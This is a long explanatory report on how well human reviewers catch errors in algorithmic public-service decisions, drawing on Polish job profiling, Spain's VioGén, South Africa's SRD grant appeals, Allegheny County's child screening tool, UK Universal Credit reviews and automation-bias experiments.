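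Internal reports that the ministry gave to researchers showed that it had tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III, rather than to estimate each person's chance of finding a job. It later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards because its data were unreliable and the ministry had fitted the formula to prior assumptions instead of the results of the analysis.

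Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018. The Tribunal held that parliament had to specify in a statute which personal data the tool could use, and that a ministerial regulation was not enough. The ruling did not depend on whether people had been given the right profile or on how rarely counsellors had objected. The government ended profiling in 2019.

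### What a low override rate can mean

The 95% figure cannot establish whether Spanish police were leaving the decision to an algorithm, though Eticas concluded from it that they were. If two police forces each assessed 1,000 women and raised 50 of the scores, both would have accepted 95%, however carefully each one reviewed them.

In the first force, the tool scores 60 women too low, and officers correct 48 of these:

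errors left among accepted scores: 12 of 950, or 1.3%

In the second, it scores 250 women too low, and officers correct 30:

errors left among accepted scores: 220 of 950, or 23%

Both forces have the same override rate, but review works well in the first and badly in the second. An agency can tell the difference only by checking a random sample of accepted cases as well as overridden ones. For VioGén, specialists could assess the sample without seeing the original score or what happened later. Counting later attacks would not be enough, because when an officer raised a woman's score, the extra protection may be what kept her safe.

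If many accepted scores turn out to be wrong, the agency also needs to know why staff didn't override them, and it will need different data to check each likely reason.

| Possible reason for few overrides | What the agency could compare |
|---|---|
| The tool is usually right | Error rates in accepted and overridden cases |
| Automation bias | Staff judgements made before and after seeing the score |
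| Lack of time | Override rates for similar cases on busy and quiet days |
| Extra paperwork for disagreeing | Override rates before and after requiring reasons for agreement too |
| Fear of blame | Recorded decisions and anonymous judgements on the same cases |

Several of these reasons can apply at once. A Spanish officer who raises a woman's risk score from low to medium has to explain why, and the unit then has to make checks at her home and workplace, which it may not have the staff to do. If the officer accepts the low score and the woman is attacked, the officer can blame the software. Experiments can isolate automation bias, but they usually leave out these pressures.

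Spain is well placed to find out more because VioGén already records whether officers agree with the score, their reasons if they do not, and later reports of violence. The ministry could use these records to publish override rates by police unit, caseload and original risk level. It could also have specialists review a sample of the scores that officers accepted.

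## South Africa: a social grant with automated refusals and limited appeals

South Africans who are refused the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant can appeal to a tribunal that can overturn the refusal, but the rules don't let them submit new evidence. The tribunal checks their cases against the same kinds of records that led to the refusals, and it rejects about 99% of appeals. Spanish police officers and Polish job counsellors, by contrast, could act on what a person told them, although they rarely did.

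The government created the grant in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. It paid R350 a month at first and has paid R370, or about US$23, since April 2024 (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, 2026). The official food poverty line is R855 a month (Roberts, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) runs the grant, and the Department of Social Development sets the rules with the agreement of the National Treasury.

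### How SASSA checks applicants

Every month SASSA checks applicants against several government databases. The Department of Social Development's *Briefing by DSD and SASSA on COVID-19 SRD Regulations and Implementation* (2022) lists the population register, tax records, unemployment insurance, student aid, the government payroll and prison records, among others. SASSA told the Western Cape Provincial Parliament (2022) that it also had applicants scored for fraud risk.

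Since 2022 SASSA has asked banks whether any account linked to an applicant's identity number received more than a set amount in the previous month, not counting social grants. The limit was R350 at first and has been R624 since August 2022. SASSA does not find out what the money was for.

Two lawyers who worked on the case, Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa, gave an example in the Daily Maverick. An unemployed person's aunt dies, and relatives send money to their account for the funeral. If they send R3,000, the bank check counts this as nearly five times the permitted income, though the applicant has none of it left after the burial. A loan, a payout from a savings club, or money held for a friend who has no account can have the same effect.

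The bank check also covers only one month at a time. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023) describes someone who earns too much to qualify in one month and nothing in the next two. A person who earned R900 in that first month would average R300 a month over the three months, well under the limit, but would still lose one payment. The institute, a think tank, was one of two groups that took the government to court over the grant.

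The databases are often out of date, which causes a different kind of error. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, High Court judge Twala (2025) recorded an estimate that the groups had taken from a 2021 report. The report found that the unemployment data were more than a year old and suggested that the checks wrongly rejected about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. This estimate predates the bank check for all applicants, so it does not measure the present system's error rate.

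### Why fewer people received the grant after 2022

New rules took effect in April 2022, and the number of approved applicants almost halved within a month. Twala gives the counts for March and April 2022. SERI, the groups' lawyers, gives those for March 2023 on its case page, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister for Social Development*.

| Month | Applications | Approved | Approval rate |
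|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

The approval rate was the same in March and April 2022, so the sudden fall came from fewer applications, not more refusals. Everybody had to reapply under the new rules, so the department had expected a temporary drop. Some people may also not have applied because they thought the stricter rules excluded them, or because they could now apply only online.

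A year later, the number of applications had mostly recovered, but the approval rate had fallen by ten percentage points. At the old rate, SASSA would have approved about 1.4 million more people in March 2023. The bank check probably explains some of the difference, but the mix of applicants may also have changed, and no published figures separate the causes.

Some refusals would have happened even without automation. The department had deliberately defined income to include "even support from family members". If a woman's brother sent her R700 for food, an official following that definition would have had to refuse her too.

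The budget also influenced the rules. The department had R44 billion, enough for 10.5 million people, but 18.3 million lived below the food poverty line. It told Parliament that it therefore "needed to add additional restrictions to remain within budget", and that the Treasury had made tighter checks a condition of the money. But in the same briefing, the department said it thought the bank check might increase the number of recipients, because better income data might correct more wrongful refusals than wrongful payments. It also planned to review the R350 limit if it did not reach 10.5 million people. The limit rose to R624 after Black Sash, a civil society group, challenged it in court.

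Low take-up then led to smaller budgets. The allocation fell to R36 billion in 2023–24 and R33.6 billion the following year. In October 2026 the finance minister reduced the current year's allocation from R36.9 billion to R35.6 billion because the grant had fewer recipients than expected, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces* (2026). If SASSA wrongly refuses eligible people, the savings can make the need look smaller than it is.

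### The appeal in practice

Applicants have 90 days to appeal and must do so online. According to Westerdale in *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant*, they enter a security PIN sent to their phone, choose a reason from a list and wait up to 90 days for a text message.

Applicants who appeal may not submit anything they did not give SASSA when they applied, and the application form has no place for extra documents. The person with the funeral money would have had to explain the deposit when applying, before knowing that SASSA would object to it, and the form did not allow an explanation.

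In December 2020, SASSA had about ten staff handling appeals alongside their other duties, according to an opposition politician's summary of a minister's answer (Masango, 2020, *SASSA only has 10 staff members to deal with R350 grant application*). Appeals now go to the Independent Tribunal for Social Assistance Appeals, whose members the minister appoints. In December 2025, two parliamentary committees recommended 22 people for it: 12 lawyers, nine doctors and one civil society representative (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). The tribunal may have other members, and it also hears appeals about other grants.

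The groups' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, put the number of SRD appeals at a million a month. If 22 people shared them equally and each worked 160 hours a month, they would have about 13 seconds per appeal. Even a tribunal ten times as large would have just over two minutes, so software must do nearly all of the checking.

In June 2022, about a million appeals from the previous round were still waiting. SASSA did not start the bank checks for appeals about August to November 2021 until May 2022, so someone wrongly refused for August 2021 could not expect the money until June 2022. By 30 September 2022, the tribunal had received 3,595,147 appeals about the next four months of the grant and decided 516,442, according to a minister's answer published by the People's Assembly. All the other grants combined had led to 2,591 appeals.

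Westerdale reports that about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals, or 1.1%, succeeded in one financial year. John Mokoele, the official in charge of appeals, credited better data checks with detecting ineligible people. Some appeals are surely unfounded, so a 99% refusal rate does not by itself prove that the tribunal is wrong. But the Institute for Economic Justice reports that from July to October 2022 every appeal against a refusal over income failed, at least 1.2 million each month. If one in a thousand had involved a misread deposit, nearly 5,000 appeals should have succeeded.

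### Why checking the same data again does not help

A man who lost his job last year may still be listed as an employed contributor in the unemployment insurance records. If he is, SASSA refuses him the grant. The tribunal that hears his appeal checks the same records, so he can win only if somebody has corrected the entry since the refusal.

The government says applicants should get the database corrected and then appeal. This could work for the man with the old job record, if the insurance fund acts within 90 days. It can't help the person with the funeral money, because the bank's record is accurate and the mistake is in treating the money as income. To correct that mistake, the tribunal would need a letter from the family or an invoice from the undertaker, which the rules do not let it consider.

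The tribunal can reverse a refusal but has no independent evidence to show which refusals are wrong. The British border officers who used Helios had the opposite problem.

Appeals were more useful before April 2022. Until then, SASSA made its first decision using government databases and checked bank accounts only if the person appealed. The ban on new evidence already applied, but the bank check could show that someone listed as employed was receiving no wages. The department expected the number of approved applicants to rise from 10.9 million to over 11 million once it had decided the million waiting appeals, which implies that it expected at least one in ten to succeed. The new rules moved the bank check to the first decision, so appeals no longer used a second source of information.

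### The High Court ruling

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, a group that campaigns for grant recipients, sued in July 2023 with statements from 79 people affected by the grant's rules. Judge Twala ruled in their favour on 23 January 2025.

The judge accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud when it pays public money to millions of people, but held that these safeguards must be reasonable and must not serve to keep out people who qualify. People can apply for other grants in person, and the judge saw no good reason to deny this option to SRD applicants, many of whom have no smartphone. The government had suggested that applicants could borrow one from relatives or a local chief.

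The judge held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular payments that the person has a legal right to receive. Under these definitions, neither the funeral money nor the brother's R700 would count.

Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the judge called it "absurd" to make applicants responsible for updating government records. SASSA's reports had described the bank check as a blunt instrument. The groups had offered a narrower alternative, in which SASSA would ignore the bank results only until it fixed the faults, but the judge declared both checks invalid. That order would leave SASSA with little more than applicants' declarations and questionnaires, so the government's concern about fraud is reasonable, even though the existing checks wrongly exclude people.

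The government had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. The judge corrected the rule by deleting the word "not" from "may not submit any evidence". But the judge thought a better appeal would not fix the other faults, because people would still have to wait too long for it.

The most contested finding is that the government used the checks and the online-only rule for the "ulterior purpose" of saving money by reducing the number of recipients. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the institute, argues in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget. The department's 2022 briefing supports this for the bank check, but the evidence is weaker for online applications, which began as a way to reach people during lockdown.

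The judge also struck down the R624 limit, the R370 payment and the rule that payments stop when the budget runs out. The government had four months to produce plans for raising the limit and the payment. It appealed instead, and in March 2025 Twala gave it permission to challenge the whole judgment.

### The appeal hearing of August 2026

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Gilbert Marcus, representing the Treasury, argued that the High Court had intruded on the government's power over spending. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports his estimate that the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how much the payment and the income limit rose. In October allAfrica reported a lower Treasury estimate: the annual cost would rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion.

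Most of that money would go to people who do not qualify now, or to larger payments. Correcting mistakes under the existing rules would cost much less. If SASSA had wrongly refused a million people, paying them R370 a month would cost R4.4 billion a year.

The government also argued that the system is fast and useful against fraud. Herman van Eeden, for the department and SASSA, said that the grant is awarded month by month and needs quick checks, and that replacing automation with people would cause "administrative paralysis" in a system with about 15 million people on it. This is a strong argument against having officials make every first decision, but a weaker one against letting people apply in person, because SASSA gets only about 80,000 new applications a month (GroundUp, *SASSA gets about 80,000 new SRD grant applications each month*). There could be a rush at first, since the groups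 say that about 14% of eligible people have no internet access (SABC News, *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026).

Judge Pieter Meyer asked the government why SASSA offices could not help people who were too poor to buy a phone. Van Eeden mentioned the offices' self-service kiosks, but Brickhill replied that SASSA had only piloted them at some offices. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that an automated refusal of survival support must come with individual reasons that the person can understand.

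The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. On that date, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the department was waiting for the ruling before finalising its policy on basic income support.

If the court upholds the order on appeals, people will be able to send the tribunal bank statements and letters, which staff will have to read. At ten minutes each, a million appeals a month would take about 1,040 full-time staff. But the number of appeals might fall. SASSA reassesses people every month, so the same outdated record can cause repeated refusals. If the tribunal accepted proof of the error once, the person might not have to appeal again.

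## Allegheny County: call screeners who disregarded faulty scores

Unlike South Africa's appeal tribunal, the staff of the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had information that the computer lacked, because they had spoken to the caller. They could also disagree with the computer's risk score. From August 2016 to December 2017, a technical fault gave them wrong scores for many families, but they often still made the decision that the correct score would have supported. The evidence for this is much stronger in cases where the score was too low than in cases where families were wrongly flagged.

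### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. Before 2016 they searched the county's records without a tool to summarise them. In a review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones.

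The Allegheny Family Screening Tool turns those records into a score from 1 to 20. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version, which was trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014. One model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again, and another estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home. The screener saw the highest score that any child in the family had received from either model. If one sibling scored 1 for another report and 15 for removal, and the other scored 10 and 3, the screener saw 15.

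The score ranks children by risk, and even the highest one does not mean that removal is likely. With a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, children who scored 20 had a 35% chance of removal within two years, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

In Allegheny, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in" flag. A supervisor could still dismiss the report but had to document the reasons. Supervisors dismissed reports on 21% of flagged children, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). De-Arteaga and colleagues, using different data, put the figure at 34%. Both figures are far above the override rates in Spain and Poland.

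The tool did not use what the caller had just said. One caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that it would ignore even an allegation such as "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Caseworkers gathered the facts and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. A supervisor then read the whole report, including the score, and made the final decision.

### Decisions made with wrong scores

The faulty scores came from database queries that wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, including a family's past contact with child welfare services. The county found and disclosed the problem, which allowed researchers to recalculate the scores that staff should have seen.

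In a later analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) counted the scoring errors in 10,946 reports. The score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and exactly right in 22%, though most errors were small. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a mandatory flag, 1,958 (69%) did not get one.

De-Arteaga and colleagues had studied 27,575 records of individual children from 11,802 reports. They left out cases that staff had to investigate by law. They reasoned that if screeners had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated children with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct. The results for displayed scores of 11 to 15 were very different:

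| Displayed score | Investigated | Received services after an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. The staff who visit families and decide whether they need services do not see the score, so they were not just repeating it. But screeners dismissed about 40 in every 100 children whose scores in this range were too low. Some of those families may have needed no investigation, so the figure is not a count of missed errors.

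Staff were using the tool, so the pattern did not come from ignoring it altogether. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the children who would have qualified for a mandatory flag, and afterwards 71%. The overall share of children they investigated stayed at about 45%, so they had shifted investigations towards the children with the highest risk scores.

Screeners also don't seem to have realised that the tool was faulty. It displayed a score without the data behind it, and the researchers think staff might have discovered the fault if they had seen the zeros in that data. Screeners looked up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct, and made their own judgements. This protected individual children, but the fault continued for over a year.

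### Why wrong flags are a different matter

Fogliato and colleagues found that other facts about a case could partly predict whether its score would be wrong, so the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been in more trouble than even their correct scores indicated.

The researchers compared families with the same correct score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. If screeners had only been correcting the computer's mistake, the odds should have been roughly equal. The study therefore shows that screeners used other information, but it does not establish what share of random errors they would have caught.

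Only 41 reports received a mandatory flag by mistake. In the 2020 study, staff investigated 57% of the wrongly flagged children, compared with 66% of all flagged children, which suggests that they resisted some of the wrong flags. In the 2022 analysis, however, a wrong flag appeared to make the odds of an investigation about 2.4 times as high as for similar families without one, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The researchers saw a hint of automation bias, but with so few cases, neither 2022 result met their standard for statistical significance.

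In Michigan and Britain, the harm came from wrong flags, and 41 cases are too few to show whether Allegheny's reviewers would have prevented such harm. Allegheny's rules may also have made wrong flags harder to correct. A screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report, but at the time did not need it to investigate a family with a low score.

### Racial disparities with and without staff

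Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores to compare staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. That rule alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and staff reduced it to 9.

The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent them a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

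| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff prevented most of the disparity that the tool would have caused on its own, but the earlier gap hardly changed. The comparison is also a little unfair to the tool, because in the corrected data its rule would have sent about 59% of these children to investigation, while staff investigated about 47%. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting the same number of cases with the tool as staff did. They found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff, both before and after its introduction.

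A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since children in one group may face more danger than those in another. The tool's decisions were more accurate in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but the staff's were more accurate in the corrected data (50.4% to 48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which were better. They also warned that an investigation can itself affect whether a child is later removed, one of the outcomes used to judge the decision.

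The county also says that the tool reduces racial disparities. Its review cites a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that the racial gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the tool. The study's results may differ from those of Fogliato and colleagues partly because it covers a later version of the tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, provides some independent support. It found that access to the score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children.

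### How screeners learned the tool's limits

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies, and too low if they had little. A family that paid for private therapy, for example, would have fewer county records than one that used public services.

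One caseworker handled a report about a family that had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The caseworker correctly predicted a high score (the tool gave a 20) but saw no use in investigating the home because the child was already in custody. In another case, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended dismissing the report, but the caseworker wanted to override it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

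Such decisions could unintentionally reduce the racial gap, because Black families tend to have more contact with public agencies. Five caseworkers also consciously allowed for bias, saying they considered a family's race when judging whether prejudice had influenced the report. Colleagues often discussed difficult cases across their cubicles, which may have corrected some individual biases.

According to the county's review, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found through interviews that screeners did not know what data the tool used or how it weighted them, despite some training. They learned much of what they knew by trial and error, changing a few details and running the tool again to see how the score changed. Some of their conclusions were wrong. Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do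 the extra work that disagreeing required.

### Critics and the county's replies

*AI Mismatches* (2025) criticises the tool for using removal from home within two years as a proxy for long-term maltreatment. Screeners are mainly concerned with whether a child is safe now, so when they disagree with a score, they may be answering a different question rather than correcting an error. The county has changed what the tool predicts once. It dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool still predicts removal, which depends partly on decisions by officials and judges.

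Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*, argues that the tool is biased against poor families because the government has more records about them. According to Cheng and colleagues, the county replied that 45% of families on public benefits got lower scores than similar families without them. The county later stopped using public assistance as an input. Neither the reply nor the change fully answers the criticism, since records of publicly funded mental health care can also be a sign of poverty.

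In a separate 2022 study, Stapleton and colleagues held discussions with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others. Many feared more surveillance of families and thought the money would be better spent helping them. The county says in its review that these concerns "did not appear justified" and that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That evidence does little to address the worry about surveillance.

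The Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* that federal officials were looking into possible discrimination against families with disabilities. The inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article by a group critical of such tools.

Erin Dalton, the department's director, defends the tool as a help to overstretched staff. She says in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

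### What may explain the result

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that independent information was a key factor in screeners' ability to disregard faulty scores, because screeners had both the call and the correct records. This is an inference from how the office worked, since nobody compared screeners with and without this information. The 2021 observations and recordings from Colorado support it. Eiermann and colleagues analysed staff discussions of 207 reports and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they often said that it relied too much on the family's past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, so staff who readily disregard wrong scores may also benefit little from correct ones.

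*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions before the tool existed. But senior staff were also far more likely to investigate in general. The finding shows that they were more independent of the tool. Showing that they caught more of its errors would require a further comparison.

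Researchers have measured how often staff disagreed with the tool, but not how much the permission to disagree contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with an office where staff had to follow the score. Having to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval probably discouraged some overrides, but staff still made others.

The effect of workload is also an inference, because neither study tested whether screeners made more mistakes on busy days. The county reports more than 80 screening decisions a day, while Dalton's figures imply about 40. If the nine caseworkers in the 2021 study had handled all of them, each would have had four to nine a day. The four supervisors would have had 10 to 20 each, or at least 24 minutes per decision in an eight-hour day, which is enough time to read a report and look up a family's history. The office may also have had more staff.

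### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, current in October 2026, describes the tool as still in use. The way it shows results to staff has changed since the fault. According to the county's 2024 review, families with a score of 18 to 20 and a child under 16 get a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number, and the software selects an investigation by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the label is "low-risk protocol" and the software selects dismissal. Supervisors can change either choice, and the county says they regularly do.

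The low-risk default matters because screeners in 2016 and 2017 were best at catching scores that were too low. If a similar fault occurred now, screeners would have to override a recommended dismissal to investigate some of the children whose scores were too low. Fewer screeners are also likely to remember working without the tool. In 2024 the county planned a training course for new staff on how the tool works, and feedback for screeners on when their overrides improve or worsen decisions.

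## How caseload and time affect the errors reviewers catch

Allegheny's call screeners seem to have had enough time to look up a family's history before they decided. Other offices can estimate whether their own reviewers have enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output in fields where errors are costly, gives the condition as:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Here *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* is the time one proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewer time available.

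### Thirty minutes or six

Suppose an office has ten reviewers, each with 360 minutes a day for reviewing flags after breaks, meetings and phone calls. Together they have 3,600 minutes, enough to spend 30 minutes on each of 120 flags. If the agency lowers the tool's threshold and gets 600 flags a day, the reviewers can either spend 6 minutes on each flag or keep spending 30 minutes and leave 480 unread.

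The table compares these choices using invented rates. In it, 40% of flags are wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of the wrong ones with 30 minutes per flag but only 30% with 6 minutes. An agency would have to measure its own rates.

| | 120 flags, 30 minutes each | 600 flags, 6 minutes each | 600 flags, 120 of them read for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 48 | 240 | 240 |
| Detected | 43 | 72 | 43 |
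| Missed | 5 | 168 | 197 |

When reviewers hurry through 600 flags, they detect 72 errors a day instead of 43, but miss 168 instead of 5. A manager who saw only the number of detected errors might think review had improved. *Flow-by-Flow* similarly argues that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while the number of undetected errors grows with volume.

Reviewers still catch more errors by hurrying through all the flags than by reading a fifth of them carefully. That would change if they caught fewer than 18% of errors in six-minute reviews, which might happen if the evidence were a year of bank statements.

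An agency cannot work out how many reviewers it needs from a tool's accuracy, either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The second system was probably better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful. On 600 cases a day, the difference would be about 57 reviews. At 30 minutes per review, that is a day's work for nearly five reviewers.

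### How waiting times grow

Even an office with enough time on average will have a queue, because flags do not arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer, the average time from a flag's arrival to the decision is:

time in the system = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews. The formula assumes that flags arrive at random at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that no flag leaves the queue unreviewed and that the office has been running this way for a long time. The table uses an average review time of 30 minutes and counts only working minutes. The last column applies the same assumptions to ten reviewers who share one queue.

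| Utilisation | Flags per reviewer per day | One reviewer | Ten reviewers, shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6 | 150 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 10.8 | 300 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 95% | 11.4 | 600 minutes | 80 minutes |

Fewer than two extra flags a day raise a lone reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 95%, and the average case then takes four times as long, including the wait. Sharing a queue among reviewers shortens this time a great deal, because a flag no longer waits behind one long case while a colleague is free. Cases also move faster when reviews vary less in length. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, a lone reviewer's average case would take 90 minutes at 80% utilisation and 315 minutes at 95%, including the wait.

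When the workload exceeds 100% of reviewers' capacity, the queue keeps growing and has no stable average length. With 600 flags a day and 30-minute reviews, the ten reviewers would fall behind by 480 flags a day. After a five-day week, 2,400 flags would be waiting, which would take 20 working days to clear even if no more arrived.

The model leaves out the time an agency spends waiting for the claimant to reply, so a real case would take longer. It also treats the length of a review as fixed, but staff under pressure may work faster, which shortens the delay but leads them to miss more errors.

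### Universal Credit reviews that find no error

Agencies can also save reviewer time by flagging fewer correct claims. In 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a machine-learning model to choose Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Review programme, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. In these reviews, an agent asks the claimant for evidence, checks it and interviews them by phone. Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence, and the department may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline.

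The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error. This matches DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which counts 243,600 incorrect claims, including underpayments, in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. DWP selected some of those claims at random and the rest using simple rules, so the 21% does not measure the new model.

In 2024–25, each agent completed an average of 1.07 reviews a day, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Agents found nothing wrong in 735,830 reviews that year. If these reviews took as long as the others, they used about 688,000 working days, or a year's work for about 3,100 people. The true figure is probably lower, because agents can close a case early if they see no sign of a problem.

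A better model could save much of this time. Agents need 500 reviews to find 100 incorrect claims if 20% of the selected claims are incorrect, but only 333 if 30% are. DWP uses machine learning to flag requests for Universal Credit advances, and found the model about three times as effective as random selection. The model also sent too many older claimants and foreign nationals for review, so the hit rate can be poor for some groups even when the average is higher.

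Even at 21%, DWP estimates that the reviews saved £1.17 billion, counting future overpayments they prevented, which is more than the roughly £358 million they cost over three years. But these sums leave out the effort the reviews required of people whose claims were correct. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, which draws on interviews with 22 claimants, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect the programme to review millions of people in the coming years.

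It is harder to say how well the existing rules pick out errors. In 2024–25 they had a hit rate of 20%, while DWP's random sampling found errors in 24% of claims. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reported that an MP had raised the same problem in 2023, asking why DWP was paying for targeting that did no better than chance. DWP replies that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. In October 2024 it estimated that targeting raised the share of claims found incorrect by about 12 percentage points.

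Agents also became much faster, averaging 1.07 reviews a day in 2024–25, up from 0.57 in 2023–24. Over the same period, the share of reviews that found an error fell from 24% to 20%. Agents may have missed more errors because they were hurried, but there were probably also fewer to find, since the overpayment rate in Universal Credit as a whole fell from 12.4% to 9.7%. Because agents completed more reviews, they found about 21 incorrect claims per 100 working days, up from 14. DWP could check whether speed had made the reviews less reliable by having a second team repeat a random sample of them.

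### Experiments on following wrong advice

Some of the largest effects of wrong advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The system's suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

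Other medical experiments had similar results. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, according to *From model failure to system harm*. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

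Language models can have this effect too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. More training may help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with written breast-imaging cases, training level had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), but the experiment involved only about 20 trainee doctors, and the researchers want a larger study to confirm the result.

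Experiments closer to office work have found less deference. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

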